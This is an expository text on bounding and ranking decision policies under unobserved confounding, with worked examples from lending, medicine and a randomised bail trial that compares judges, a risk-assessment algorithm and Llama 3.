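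In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) argue that limits on past choices are hard to think about when judges, doctors or managers made those choices. Several people may also have shaped one decision, as when a bank offers a loan and the applicant then accepts or declines it. Rambachan and colleagues instead limit how far the average unseen outcome can differ from the average seen outcome among people with the same recorded context. This resembles the bounded variation assumption from the previous section, but the limit can depend on the context. One version assumes that the unseen rate is at most some multiple of the seen rate.

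Rambachan and colleagues studied 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The bank could not see whether the other applicants would have defaulted. The researchers assumed that these applicants were between one and two times as likely to default as similar people who got loans, and built a risk score that used the upper limit. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applications, switching to this score from one based on funded loans alone would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

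They also examined how accurately a standard credit score predicted default. Its mean squared error was 0.143 among funded loans, and between 0.138 and 0.182 among all applications if unfunded applicants were at most twice as likely to default as similar funded ones. The error was 24% larger for people with below-median incomes than for those with higher incomes. This gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. A loan officer may find this tipping point, which is about default, easier to judge than one about the odds of acceptance.

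The size of a limit on the ratio between unseen and seen outcome rates depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Advisor 1's lead disappears if the unseen satisfaction rates differ from the seen ones by a factor of 1.5, or a factor of 2 if we count dissatisfied people instead. Λ covers both outcomes because it limits choices among people who would be satisfied and among those who would not. For rare outcomes such as default, usually only one side matters. With a default rate of 2% and Λ = 2, the formula gives a range of 1% to 4%, the same as halving and doubling the rate.

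A limit on outcomes also requires a guess. Someone who knows why patients turn down surgery may find Λ easier to judge, while someone who has seen how similar patients fared may prefer to limit outcomes.

### Choosing a value for Λ

The main objection to all these models is that nobody knows the right limit. Analysts cannot determine it from the log, because any log of this kind is consistent with Λ = 1 and with much larger values. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the model to choose treatment rules in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, and write that policymakers select Λ based on their prior beliefs.

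Those beliefs can be badly wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe a 1990 review of observational studies which concluded that the data strongly supported the idea that dietary carotenoids reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who received beta carotene, a carotenoid. The results probably differed because people who take vitamin supplements tend to be healthier and better off to begin with.

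The limit also applies to every person, which makes any finite Λ hard to take literally. If an optician has told someone that their eyes are unsuitable for surgery, their odds of having it are close to zero. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) discusses an alternative by Bonvini and Kennedy that limits the proportion of people affected by hidden confounding. A few extreme cases then do not violate the assumption, though the analyst has to choose the proportion to allow.

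An analyst can avoid choosing Λ by reporting the tipping point, the smallest Λ that would overturn the conclusion. The best-known success of this approach came in the debate over smoking, after the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested in 1958 that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers got more lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that, to explain the whole association, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Few people found this plausible, which strengthened the case against smoking.

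A tipping point of 2 is much harder to interpret than a factor of nine. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) acknowledges that it is hard to judge whether such a value is reasonable. With only 100 disputed cases, sampling error is large enough that the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for Advisor 1's lead reaches zero when Λ is only about 1.2. A much larger log with the same proportions would raise that figure towards 2.

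Benchmarking uses the recorded factors to judge how strong the hidden ones might be. Jin and colleagues leave out each recorded factor in turn and measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change. Suppose that 35 of the 50 younger people in the disputed cases had surgery, compared with 25 of the 50 older people. Their odds of surgery are 2.33 and 1, respectively, and the overall odds are 1.5, so leaving out age changes the odds by a factor of up to about 1.6. A hidden factor that affected choices as much as age would then fit within Λ = 1.6, which is below the tipping point.

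But the hidden factors may not resemble age. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) notes that benchmarks limit the actual confounder only if the analyst makes the strong assumption that it is comparable to the recorded factors. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) recommends benchmarking mainly when researchers already have a good idea of what drives people's choices, and warns that the method cannot rule out omitted confounders.

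Benchmarks are least reassuring when the log records few factors. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) took data with 22 factors, treated some as hidden, and measured how important those were relative to the rest. The hidden factors were mostly less important when 19 factors were observed, but mostly more important when only 3 were. A log with only age and prescription is closer to the second case, and several hidden factors could act together, so a benchmark based on age alone could be far too low.

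A randomised trial can show that a proposed Λ is too small. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, compute an interval from observational records for each value of Λ and compare it with the effect found in a trial. If the trial result falls outside the interval by more than chance would explain, they reject that value of Λ. The smallest value they cannot reject is a lower bound on the true confounding.

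De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested the method on the Women's Health Initiative, a US study of hormone replacement therapy that included a trial and an observational part. The observational data suggested that the therapy protected women against heart disease and stroke, but the trial suggested the opposite. A later analysis traced much of the discrepancy to how long women had already been taking hormones. The researchers therefore compared the full data with data on women who had not used hormones before.

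| Outcome | Women included | Tipping point | Lower bound on Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | All | 1.164 | 1.224 |
| Heart disease | No previous use | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Stroke | All | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Stroke | No previous use | 1.017 | 1.052 |

In three of the four rows, the lower bound is above the tipping point, so the confounding was strong enough to overturn the observational result. The exception is heart disease among women with no previous use, but the tipping point there is only 1.017, so a tiny amount of confounding could still explain the result. A Λ of only about 1.2 was enough to make a harmful treatment look protective.

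A lower bound on Λ can discredit a conclusion but cannot confirm one, because the true Λ may be much larger. The bound is especially loose when the hidden factor only weakly predicts the outcome. It also misses biases that cancel out on average and confounding among kinds of people who were not in the trial. The method assumes that people with the same recorded context respond to treatment the same way on average in both datasets. If they do not, that difference can be mistaken for confounding.

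Jin and colleagues used random assignment in another way to choose Λ for a US study of job training. Eligibility for the training was random, but people decided whether to take it. Eligibility therefore served as an instrument, which gave separate bounds on the effect of training. Jin and colleagues chose the smallest Λ for which the lower bound from the sensitivity model was no higher than the lower bound from the instrument. This bases Λ on evidence, but only on that one lower bound from the instrument.

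An analyst with an instrument can also combine it with Λ. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) derives the sharp bounds that follow from both assumptions. In the paper's numerical experiments, adding an instrument narrowed the confidence sets. Together, the two assumptions also have implications that can be checked in the data. If the check fails, either the instrument is invalid or Λ is too small.

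## Can two advisors with overlapping intervals still be ranked?

It may still be possible to rank two advisors whose intervals overlap almost completely, because many of the same unseen outcomes affect both. With no assumption about hidden factors, the value of following Advisor 1 lies between 54% and 84%. For Advisor 2, 680 of the 1,000 people did what it would have recommended, and 515 of them are satisfied, so the value of following it lies between 51.5% and 83.5%.

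Using only the disputed cases, an analyst can bound Advisor 1's lead between −3.5 and +6.5 percentage points, a width of 10 points. Subtracting one advisor's interval from the other's gives a width of 62 points, from −29.5 to +32.5.

The extra width comes from the 900 cases where the advisors agree. In 260 of them, the person did the opposite of what both advisors recommended, so the log does not contain the outcome of following the advice. Subtracting the intervals allows all 260 people to be dissatisfied after following Advisor 1 and satisfied after following Advisor 2, which is impossible because the advice is the same. These unknown outcomes add equally to both advisors' values, so they cancel when the values are subtracted.

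| Cases | People | Lead from subtracting the intervals (points) | Lead from bounding the difference directly (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 900 | −26 to +26 | 0 |
| Disputed | 100 | −3.5 to +6.5 | −3.5 to +6.5 |
| All | 1,000 | −29.5 to +32.5 | −3.5 to +6.5 |

Zhang, Weiss and colleagues (2020) note in *Selecting and Ranking Individualized Treatment Rules with Unmeasured Confounding* that comparing a rule with itself is the easiest way to see why subtracting one interval from another is a mistake. Subtracting Advisor 1's interval from itself gives −30 to +30 points, although the true difference is zero.

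Writing a₁ and a₂ for the two advisors' recommendations, the difference in value is

E[Y(a₁)] − E[Y(a₂)] = E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₂) | a₁ ≠ a₂] · P(a₁ ≠ a₂).

With two possible actions, the log contains one of the two outcomes for each disputed case. The missing outcome could be 0 or 1, so the width of the worst-case interval is P(a₁ ≠ a₂), the share of disputed cases. Byambadalai (2022), in *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness*, derives sharp bounds of this kind for a switch from one policy to another. The lower bound applies when the people who gain access to a treatment benefit least from it and the people who lose access would have benefited most.

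Bounding the difference directly doesn't help when comparing an advisor with what people already do. In the log, 72% of people are satisfied now, so only the advisor's value is uncertain and there is no shared uncertainty to cancel.

The narrower interval for Advisor 1's lead still includes zero, as it must for any log of this kind, so the company needs an assumption or an experiment to rank the advisors. But the assumption can now be weaker. Bounding the difference directly gave a tipping point of Λ = 2, whereas subtracting the intervals gives about 1.2 if the agreed surgery cases share one recorded context and the agreed glasses cases share another.

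### Which measures of performance benefit?

*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) turns this cancellation into a general method. It compares a proposed policy, which uses only the recorded context, with the existing decisions of people who may know more. For example, a hospital may want to know whether an algorithm would be better than its doctors at deciding which patients to test for a disease. The log shows whether a patient has the disease only if the doctor ordered the test.

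Let D be the doctor's decision, T the algorithm's, and Y(1) the result that a test would give. The method splits performance into eight joint probabilities,

v_y(t, d) = P(T = t, D = d, Y(1) = y).

The log contains the four shares with d = 1. For the other four, it contains only sums. For example, it includes the share of patients whom neither the doctor nor the algorithm would test, but not how many of them are ill.

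A decision is accurate if it tests someone who is ill or passes over someone who is healthy. The algorithm's accuracy minus the doctors' is therefore

[v₁(1,1) + v₁(1,0) + v₀(0,1) + v₀(0,0)] − [v₁(1,1) + v₁(0,1) + v₀(1,0) + v₀(0,0)] = v₁(1,0) + v₀(0,1) − v₁(0,1) − v₀(1,0).

Two terms cancel. The first, v₁(1,1), is already in the log, so canceling it doesn't narrow the interval. The second, v₀(0,0), is the share of healthy patients whom both advisors would pass over, and the log doesn't contain it.

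Guerdan and colleagues call the difference in performance between two policies the regret. Their baseline regret interval subtracts separate bounds for each policy, while their δ-regret interval bounds the difference directly. They prove that how much narrower the δ-regret interval is depends on α, the width of the possible range for v₀(0,0). For accuracy, it is narrower by at least 2α, because the baseline counts the same uncertainty once for each policy. If both policies pass over the same half of all patients and nothing is known about how many of those patients are ill, α is 0.5 and the δ-regret interval is narrower by at least 100 percentage points.

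The saving differs for other measures. There is none for positive predictive value, the share of selected patients who are ill, because it doesn't depend on the patients whom both policies pass over, and the log already contains the results for those whom both select. For negative predictive value, the share of passed-over patients who are healthy, the saving is at least 2α divided by the share of patients that the more selective policy passes over. This is at least as large as the 2α guaranteed for accuracy, although the unseen terms cancel completely only if both policies pass over the same number of patients.

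Suppose the company uses the surgery log to compare the share of people who would be satisfied if everyone each advisor tells to have surgery had it. Subtracting one advisor's interval from the other's gives an interval for the difference that is 80 percentage points wide, while bounding the difference directly gives one that is 16 points wide. Half of those 16 points still come from people both advisors tell to have surgery, because the same 160 unseen outcomes are divided by 500 for Advisor 1 but by 400 for Advisor 2.

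The method works with any assumption that limits the unseen rate of illness among patients with the same recorded context, including the marginal sensitivity model and instruments. For the marginal sensitivity model, Guerdan and colleagues assume only that the unseen rate is within a factor of Λ of the seen rate. The full model, like the formula in the previous section, also limits the rate of healthy patients, so Guerdan and colleagues' intervals can be wider than necessary.

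In a simulation, the δ-regret interval for the share of ill patients that a policy selects excluded zero for Λ up to 2.3, compared with 1.4 for the baseline interval. In small samples, however, the baseline interval contained the true difference more often, because its extra width compensated for errors in estimating its endpoints.

### An application to healthcare enrolment

Guerdan and colleagues applied the method to a US programme that gives extra care to high-risk patients. Doctors decided whom to enrol, with help from an algorithm's risk score. The proposed policy would remove doctors from the decision and enrol everyone above the 55th percentile of predicted cost. The study used about 48,000 synthetic records, which protect patients' privacy but keep the averages and correlations of the original records.

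The programme had enrolled only about 1% of patients, too few for useful intervals without strong assumptions. The researchers therefore built a smaller sample from all 452 enrolled patients and 2,000 randomly chosen others, which raised the enrolment rate to about 18%. The doctor each patient saw might have served as an instrument, but the researchers had no record of this, so they used the marginal sensitivity model with a limit of 1.2.

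The comparison used negative predictive values. The δ-regret interval excluded zero for every patient group except White patients under 65, suggesting that the algorithm alone would do worse than doctors who had its help. The baseline interval included zero for every group except patients aged 65 and over. With the same data and assumption, an analyst using the baseline would have found no clear difference for most patients.

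If turning away a sick patient is ten times as bad as enrolling a healthy one, the δ-regret interval implies that the algorithm alone would also have the higher expected loss. The direct method helps most here because the baseline gives the most weight to uncertainty about patients whom neither policy enrols.

This is better evidence about the method than about the programme. Guerdan and colleagues warn that their analysis is narrow and that synthetic data limit what it can show. The enrolment rate in the sample is also 18 times the real rate, so the intervals describe a mix of patients that the programme never had. A limit of 1.2 is also modest, because the full data in the hormone therapy study described earlier implied confounding at least that strong.

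### More than two advisors

With more advisors, the company can bound the difference between each pair and say that one advisor beats another if the whole interval is above zero. *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies* (Kasy, 2016) shows that bounds on treatment effects generally give only a partial ranking of policies, which leaves some pairs unranked.

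Suppose the company builds Advisor 3, which differs from Advisor 1 only in 100 cases where Advisors 1 and 2 both recommend glasses and Advisor 3 recommends surgery. Of these 100 people, 40 had surgery, and 28 of them are satisfied. The other 60 kept their glasses, and 45 of them are satisfied. If all 100 share one recorded context, the leads are as follows.

| Comparison | Lead at face value (points) | Lead with Λ = 1.5 (points) |
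|---|---|---|
| Advisor 1 over Advisor 2 | +2.5 | +1.0 to +3.8 |
| Advisor 1 over Advisor 3 | +0.5 | −0.6 to +1.7 |
| Advisor 3 over Advisor 2 | +2.0 | −0.7 to +4.4 |

At face value, Advisor 1 is best and Advisor 2 is worst. With Λ = 1.5, Advisor 1 still ranks above Advisor 2, but Advisor 3 cannot be ranked against either, so either Advisor 1 or Advisor 3 could be the best.

These pairwise comparisons can't form a cycle. If Advisor A does better than B in every world that the data and assumptions allow, and B does better than C in every such world, then A does better than C in all of them too. So with a finite number of advisors, there is at least one that no other advisor beats in every such world.

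Zhang and colleagues ranked six rules for treating malaria, using data from a 1969–1976 project in Nigeria. The treatment combined insecticide spraying with frequent doses of a drug. Under the six rules, the treatment would go to the youngest 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of people. They used Rosenbaum's limit Γ on how much the odds of treatment can differ between two similar people.

| Γ | Rules still unbeaten (share treated, youngest first) |
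|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, 80%, 100% |
| 2 | 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% |
| 3 | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% |
| 6 | All six, including treating nobody |

Three rules remain unbeaten even at Γ = 1, which assumes no hidden confounding. Unlimited data would give a complete ranking in that case, so those ties reflect sampling error. The additional ties at higher values of Γ reflect possible confounding. Six rules give 30 possible claims that one beats another, and some could look true by chance. The researchers used half of the data to decide which claims to test first and the other half to test them.

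The rule that looks best without confounding may not be the safest choice. The rules that treat only the youngest 20% or 40% of children were not among the best at Γ = 1, but at Γ = 4 they still beat treating nobody, while the broader rules no longer did. The treatment seemed to help young children most, and a large effect is harder to attribute to confounding alone.

A partial ranking can still narrow the choice or identify the best option. Han (2019), in *Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Partial Welfare Ordering*, studies plans that choose a second treatment after seeing the result of the first. In an example with simulated data, the bounds narrowed the candidates for best plan from eight to two. With real data on schooling and job training, Han could not rank every plan but could still conclude that the best one offers training only to people with low earnings.

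What the company wants to maximise also affects which policies it can rank. Kasy used data from Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small or large classes, although some then switched. Kasy could not rank the policies considered using random assignment alone, but could rank some of them after adding monotonicity assumptions. Moving teachers towards poorer pupils clearly helped if the aim was to raise low scores, but the effect was unclear if the aim was to raise high scores.

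A fixed budget can make ranking harder. Kasy proves that no two policies with the same budget can be ranked from the data if and only if the data are consistent with treatment effects proportional to each person's cost of treatment. For example, suppose a clinic can afford a fixed number of operations, all at the same price. If the data don't rule out that surgery helps everyone equally, they can't show that one way of choosing patients is better than another.

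### Successive versions of one model

A new version of a model usually gives mostly the same advice as the old one. If an update changes the advice in 1% of cases, the worst-case interval for the change in value is 1 point wide. If everyone follows the advice, the company can therefore rule out a gain or loss of more than 1 point, whatever the hidden factors are.

That doesn't make the two versions easier to rank. Kasy shows that two policies can be ranked if the average width of the interval for the treatment's effect in the disputed cases is smaller than the size of the true average difference there. An interval that contains both zero and the true difference must be at least as wide as that difference. The share of disputed cases doesn't affect this condition, because a smaller share shrinks the overall difference and the overall width by the same proportion. It does affect sampling error,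 since a log of 1,000 decisions would contain only 10 disputed cases between these versions, compared with 100 between Advisors 1 and 2.

Small updates can also add up. Suppose ten updates each change the advice in a different 1% of cases, and no version is clearly worse than the one before it. Each update could still have lowered satisfaction by almost a point, and the last version could be nearly 10 points worse than the first. It would help to also compare each new version with a fixed early one, because the cases where their advice differs accumulate and provide a larger sample.

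A company can also restrict an update to changes that it can evaluate. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) considers policies for choosing tools when the log contains no trials of some actions. Where the new and old policies disagree, the method keeps the old choice unless the log contains trials of both choices. This makes the change in value identifiable even when neither policy's own value is. But the result relies on randomised logging, so it does not cover hidden factors that affect people's choices.

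### When do two pieces of free text agree?

Advisors 1 and 2 can recommend only surgery or glasses, so it is easy to see whether they agree. Language models write paragraphs, which rarely match word for word. The wording can differ, but the outcomes cancel only if following either text leads to the same outcome for the person. Two answers that both recommend surgery may still disagree if they suggest different types of surgery or different times to have it.

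Sorting the texts into broad categories narrows the interval but can hide differences that matter. Suppose that in 50 of the cases where both advisors recommended surgery, they recommended different types. Of these 50 people, 30 had one of the two recommended types and 20 kept their glasses. The log lacks one relevant outcome for each of the 30 and both for each of the 20, which adds 70 unseen outcomes and widens the worst-case interval from 10 points to 17.

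An analyst can allow for mistakes in the sorting, whether people or another language model did it. Each pair of texts wrongly counted as agreeing can shift the total difference by at most one satisfied person in either direction. If up to 2% of all cases are mistakes of this kind, the range for Advisor 1's lead widens from between −3.5 and +6.5 points to between −5.5 and +8.5. The analyst can estimate that percentage by checking a random sample of the agreed pairs by hand.

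Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Kasy's framework covers this because it allows policies that recommend an action with some probability. Suppose that for a certain kind of patient, the old version recommends surgery in 70% of runs and the new one in 60%. If the analyst runs each version once, the two answers will disagree 46% of the time. But two runs of the old version would disagree 42% of the time, even though both runs follow the same policy and so have the same value. Only the 10-point gap between the probabilities affects the comparison, so the analyst should run each version several times on each context and compare the rates.

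Conversations are harder to compare because a model may ask questions before it gives advice. If the new version asks about dry eyes and the old one never did, the log does not contain the answer, so the analyst cannot tell what the new version would have recommended. Without a further assumption, the analyst must count the case as disputed.

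## What did a court trial show about an algorithm and a judge?

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seeing an algorithm's advice did not clearly improve judges' bail decisions, and the algorithm alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judges did (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). The second result holds without assuming any limit on hidden confounding, even though the judges may have known things that were not in the records.

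### The trial and its missing outcomes

At a first hearing after an arrest, a judge in Dane County either releases the arrestee without payment or requires cash bail. The algorithm, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with other information, such as the court's resources, and recommends release or bail.

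The researchers chose at random the cases in which the judge saw the scores and the recommendation. Their data cover 1,891 first arrests.

| Algorithm's recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases without the score | Cases with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 510 | 543 |
| Release | Bail | 89 | 70 |
| Bail | Release | 195 | 162 |
| Bail | Bail | 149 | 173 |
| All | | 943 | 948 |

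Judges agreed with the algorithm's recommendation in 70% of cases when they had not seen it and in 76% when they had. When judges and the algorithm disagreed, the algorithm was usually harsher. Of the arrestees, 18% later missed a court date, 25% reoffended (as measured by a new arrest), and 5% reoffended violently. The main results concern reoffending of any kind.

Ben-Michael and colleagues treat each decision as a prediction of whether the arrestee would reoffend if released. A false positive is imposing bail on someone who would not have reoffended if released, and a false negative is releasing someone who then reoffends.

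An arrestee's later behaviour shows whether a decision to release them without bail was correct. But if the judge demands bail, nobody learns what the arrestee would have done if released without it. Even an arrestee who pays and goes free may behave differently with money at stake. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study determine which outcomes, or labels, the data contain. There may also be unmeasured confounders, such as how the arrestee behaves at the hearing.

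### Why the effect of showing the score is known exactly

Let s be the share of arrestees who would not reoffend if released. The judge either releases such a person, which is correct and visible in the data, or demands bail, which is a false positive that nobody can see. In each group of cases, therefore,

share of false positives = s − share released who did not reoffend.

Nobody knows s, but random assignment makes it the same with and without the score, apart from chance. It disappears when we subtract one group from the other:

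false positives with the score − false positives without it = share released who did not reoffend, without the score − the same share with it.

The data contain both terms on the right. Suppose that judges released 55% of arrestees who then did not reoffend when they had no score, and 53% when they had one. Showing the score would then have raised false positives by 2 percentage points. This holds whether most of the bail that judges demanded was unnecessary or hardly any of it was. (The journal version prints the two terms on the right in the wrong order, but the theorem that follows has the correct sign.)

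Researchers can observe false negatives directly in both groups, so they can calculate exactly, apart from sampling error, how showing the score affects both kinds of error. This holds however much worse one kind is than the other.

This argument makes no assumption about why judges decide as they do, but it requires that the score affect arrestees only through the judge's decision. If a judge told an arrestee about a high score and the warning changed how that person behaved, s would no longer be the same in both groups. The argument also requires that seeing the score in one case not affect decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this second assumption more credible.

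### Why the algorithm alone can only be bounded

The algorithm never made the final decision, so the trial did not test it alone. But its recommendation is known in every case, so the comparison depends only on the disputed cases, as it does with two advisors.

This comparison covers the 943 cases in which the judge had no score, and it ignores sampling error and the recorded differences between arrestees. In 195 of these cases, the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended bail. The algorithm was right if the person reoffended, and the judge was right if not. In another 89, the judge demanded bail and the algorithm recommended release, so nobody knows which was right.

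Let r be the number of the 195 who reoffended, and q the number of the 89 who would have reoffended if released. The algorithm's errors minus the judge's are

(195 − r) − r + q − (89 − q) = 106 − 2r + 2q.

We can compute r from the data, but q could be anything from 0 to 89. Even if q is 0, the judge made fewer errors if r is below 53, or about 27% of the 195. We could be certain that the algorithm would have made fewer errors only if r were above 142, or about 73%.

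The same reasoning gives bounds for each kind of error. The last column supposes that 50 of the 195 reoffended.

| Error | Algorithm's errors minus the judge's | If r = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 106 − r to 195 − r | +56 to +145 |
| False negatives | −r to 89 − r | −50 to +39 |
| All errors | 106 − 2r to 284 − 2r | +6 to +184 |

The easiest result to show is that the algorithm causes more false positives, which is certain if fewer than 106 of the 195 reoffended. The interval for false negatives includes zero unless more than 89 of them reoffended.

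These intervals can exclude zero because of how the study scores decisions. For each arrestee, exactly one of the two decisions is correct, so the choice always changes the score. When someone is released and does not reoffend, we know that release was correct and that bail would have been wrong. In the surgery log, every interval included zero because the choice of treatment might have made no difference to anyone's satisfaction.

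Randomisation narrows the bounds further. Using only the cases without the score, the interval for all errors is 178 cases wide, or 19 percentage points. When judges saw the score, they demanded bail in only 70 cases where the algorithm recommended release, so more people in that category went free and their behaviour could be observed. Because cases were assigned at random, similar people in the other group would have behaved the same way on average. This cuts the width to about 15 points or less. Recorded characteristics can narrow it again, because the analyst can use the more informative group for each kind of arrestee.

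### What the trial found

Seeing the score had no statistically significant effect on judges' false positives, false negatives or total errors, either overall or among white, non-white, male or female arrestees. Judges also did not get clearly better at overriding the algorithm when it was wrong.

The algorithm alone would have produced significantly more false positives than judges without the score, both overall and for non-white and male arrestees. It would also have made more errors in total for non-white arrestees. Differences in false negatives were generally not significant.

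Whether these results favour the judge depends on how bad each error is. Let c be the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. In the simplified calculation above, the judge is certainly preferable if c is greater than r/(106 − r), which is about 0.9 when r is 50. In the full analysis, which allows for sampling error and recorded characteristics, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge preferable if c was at least 1.78. They tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 and never found the algorithm preferable.

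So the trial favours the judge if unnecessary bail is nearly twice as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. The overall comparison is inconclusive if the two errors are equally bad, or if a new crime is worse than unnecessary bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues, however, describe their result as favouring the judge when the two errors are about equally bad.

No value of c favours the algorithm, but this is weaker evidence against the algorithm than it looks. Even if unnecessary bail counted as harmless, the simplified bounds could favour the algorithm only if more than 89 of the 195 people, or about 46%, reoffended. In most circumstances, the judge's 89 unchecked bail decisions leave too much doubt for the bounds to favour the algorithm.

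The thresholds differ for the other outcomes. The 2024 version of the study found that the judge was preferable if c was at least 1.63 for missed court dates and at least 0.35 for violent crime. At 0.35, a violent crime would be almost three times as bad as unnecessary bail. The threshold for violent crime is low because violent reoffending was rare, so most of the algorithm's extra bail would have been unnecessary by that measure.

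The trial data can also test algorithms that had no part in the trial, if an analyst can compute what they would have recommended. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3 the same information about each arrestee and asked it to choose between release and bail. It too produced more false positives than the judges, overall and in every subgroup, with no clear difference in false negatives. This is limited evidence about language models in general, because Llama 3 dates from 2024 and the researchers report results from only one prompt. That prompt told the model to avoid both unnecessary jail and excessive risk but not how to weigh them, and a different prompt might have made it more lenient.

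A judge could also use the algorithm only in certain cases. The researchers looked for the best simple rules based on the three scores. The best rule for when to show judges the score was to show it only if the arrestee was flagged for violence and had fairly high scores for the other two risks. This reduced errors by about 1 case in 100, compared with never showing the score.

The best rule for when to follow the algorithm's recommendation was similar, and it improved the worst-case result by only 0.004, or 4 cases in 1,000. The method overrides the judge only where the algorithm would do better even if every unseen outcome counted against it. The algorithm might do better in many other cases too, but the trial cannot show whether it does, so this result does not mean that judges should rarely follow the algorithm.

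These interim results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not a final analysis.

### Is behaviour after release the right standard?

The study counts bail as correct for anyone who would reoffend if released, even if bail would not stop that person from reoffending. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Earlier work on the same trial separated arrestees who would reoffend only if released from those who would reoffend either way, but that distinction requires stronger assumptions.

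The standard implicitly gives bail the same value for everyone, whether or not it prevents a crime and whether the person pays at once or stays in jail. To see this, we can subtract c from the loss of both decisions for everyone who would not reoffend if released. This doesn't change how the two decisions compare, because both losses fall by the same amount. Releasing someone who reoffends still has a loss of 1, releasing someone who does not now has a loss of −c, and bail always has a loss of 0.

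The bounds are informative because this value is fixed. If the surgery company copied the method by calling surgery correct for everyone who would be satisfied with it, it would count surgery as correct for easygoing people who would be just as happy with glasses. The comparison would then no longer show whether the advice improves satisfaction.

### The debate over counterfactual losses

A loss is a number that measures how bad a decision is. A counterfactual loss depends on both what happened and what would have happened under the options not taken. The bail study uses one, which penalises bail according to how the person would have behaved if released.

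Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, studied when data can rank policies under such a loss. They assumed that past decisions were as good as random among people with the same recorded context. Even then, they proved, the data determine the difference between every pair of policies only if the loss is additive. With two options, this means that it has the form

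loss(d, y₀, y₁) = w₀(d, y₀) + w₁(d, y₁) + h(y₀, y₁),

where d is the decision and y₀ and y₁ are the outcomes under the two options. Each w involves only one of the outcomes. The term h can involve both, but it does not depend on the decision, so it cancels when we compare policies. Data of this kind show how often each outcome occurs under each option, but not which outcomes go together in the same person.

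The bail study's loss is additive because it uses only the outcome under release. Koch and Imai also proved that, with two options, every additive loss ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss that ignores what would have happened under the option not taken. The rewritten bail standard above is an example. So critics of counterfactual losses can accept the trial's comparisons without accepting counterfactual losses in general.

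With three or more options, additive losses can represent preferences that no ordinary loss can. For example, if a judge can release, supervise or detain someone, an additive loss can penalise detention when supervision would have been enough. It can't include an extra penalty for releasing someone who would have reoffended only without supervision, because that penalty depends jointly on what the same person would do if released and if supervised.

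The debate is mainly about losses that are not additive, such as those that express the medical principle "first, do no harm" by treating a death caused by treatment as worse than a failure to save a life. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, gave an example in which this leads to an absurd choice. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/7, independently. Suppose we currently have to use the first gun and can switch to the second. Switching would save a person who would otherwise have died with probability 6/42, and kill one who would otherwise have lived with probability 5/42. If a life saved counts for half as much as a life lost, the value of switching is

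0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21,

so the rule says to keep the more dangerous gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil proposed averaging over chance before applying the unequal weights. Each person's chance of survival rises from 5/6 to 6/7, so switching has a positive value of 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84. They accept that unequal weights can make sense when the outcome depends on a person's fixed characteristics. For example, two snakebite antidotes might each fail in people with a different genetic condition. Switching would then harm particular people, even if nobody could identify them in advance.

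Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raised a different problem using three hypothetical tuberculosis treatment options. They ranked the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

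Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half. But no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for at least two thirds. A doctor who switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many people as it harmed could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse than no treatment by the same test. If we treat the ranks as values, all three options have the same average, 3.5. Comparing averages cannot produce such a cycle, so the earlier pairwise rankings of advisors could not form one.

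In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) replied that such preferences are consistent if they apply to all of each person's possible outcomes, not only the one that occurs. The cycle arises because Sawant and Stensrud treat one choice among three treatments as three separate choices between two. Scoring all three together always gives a consistent ranking. The drawback is that the ranking of two treatments can then depend on whether a third is available.

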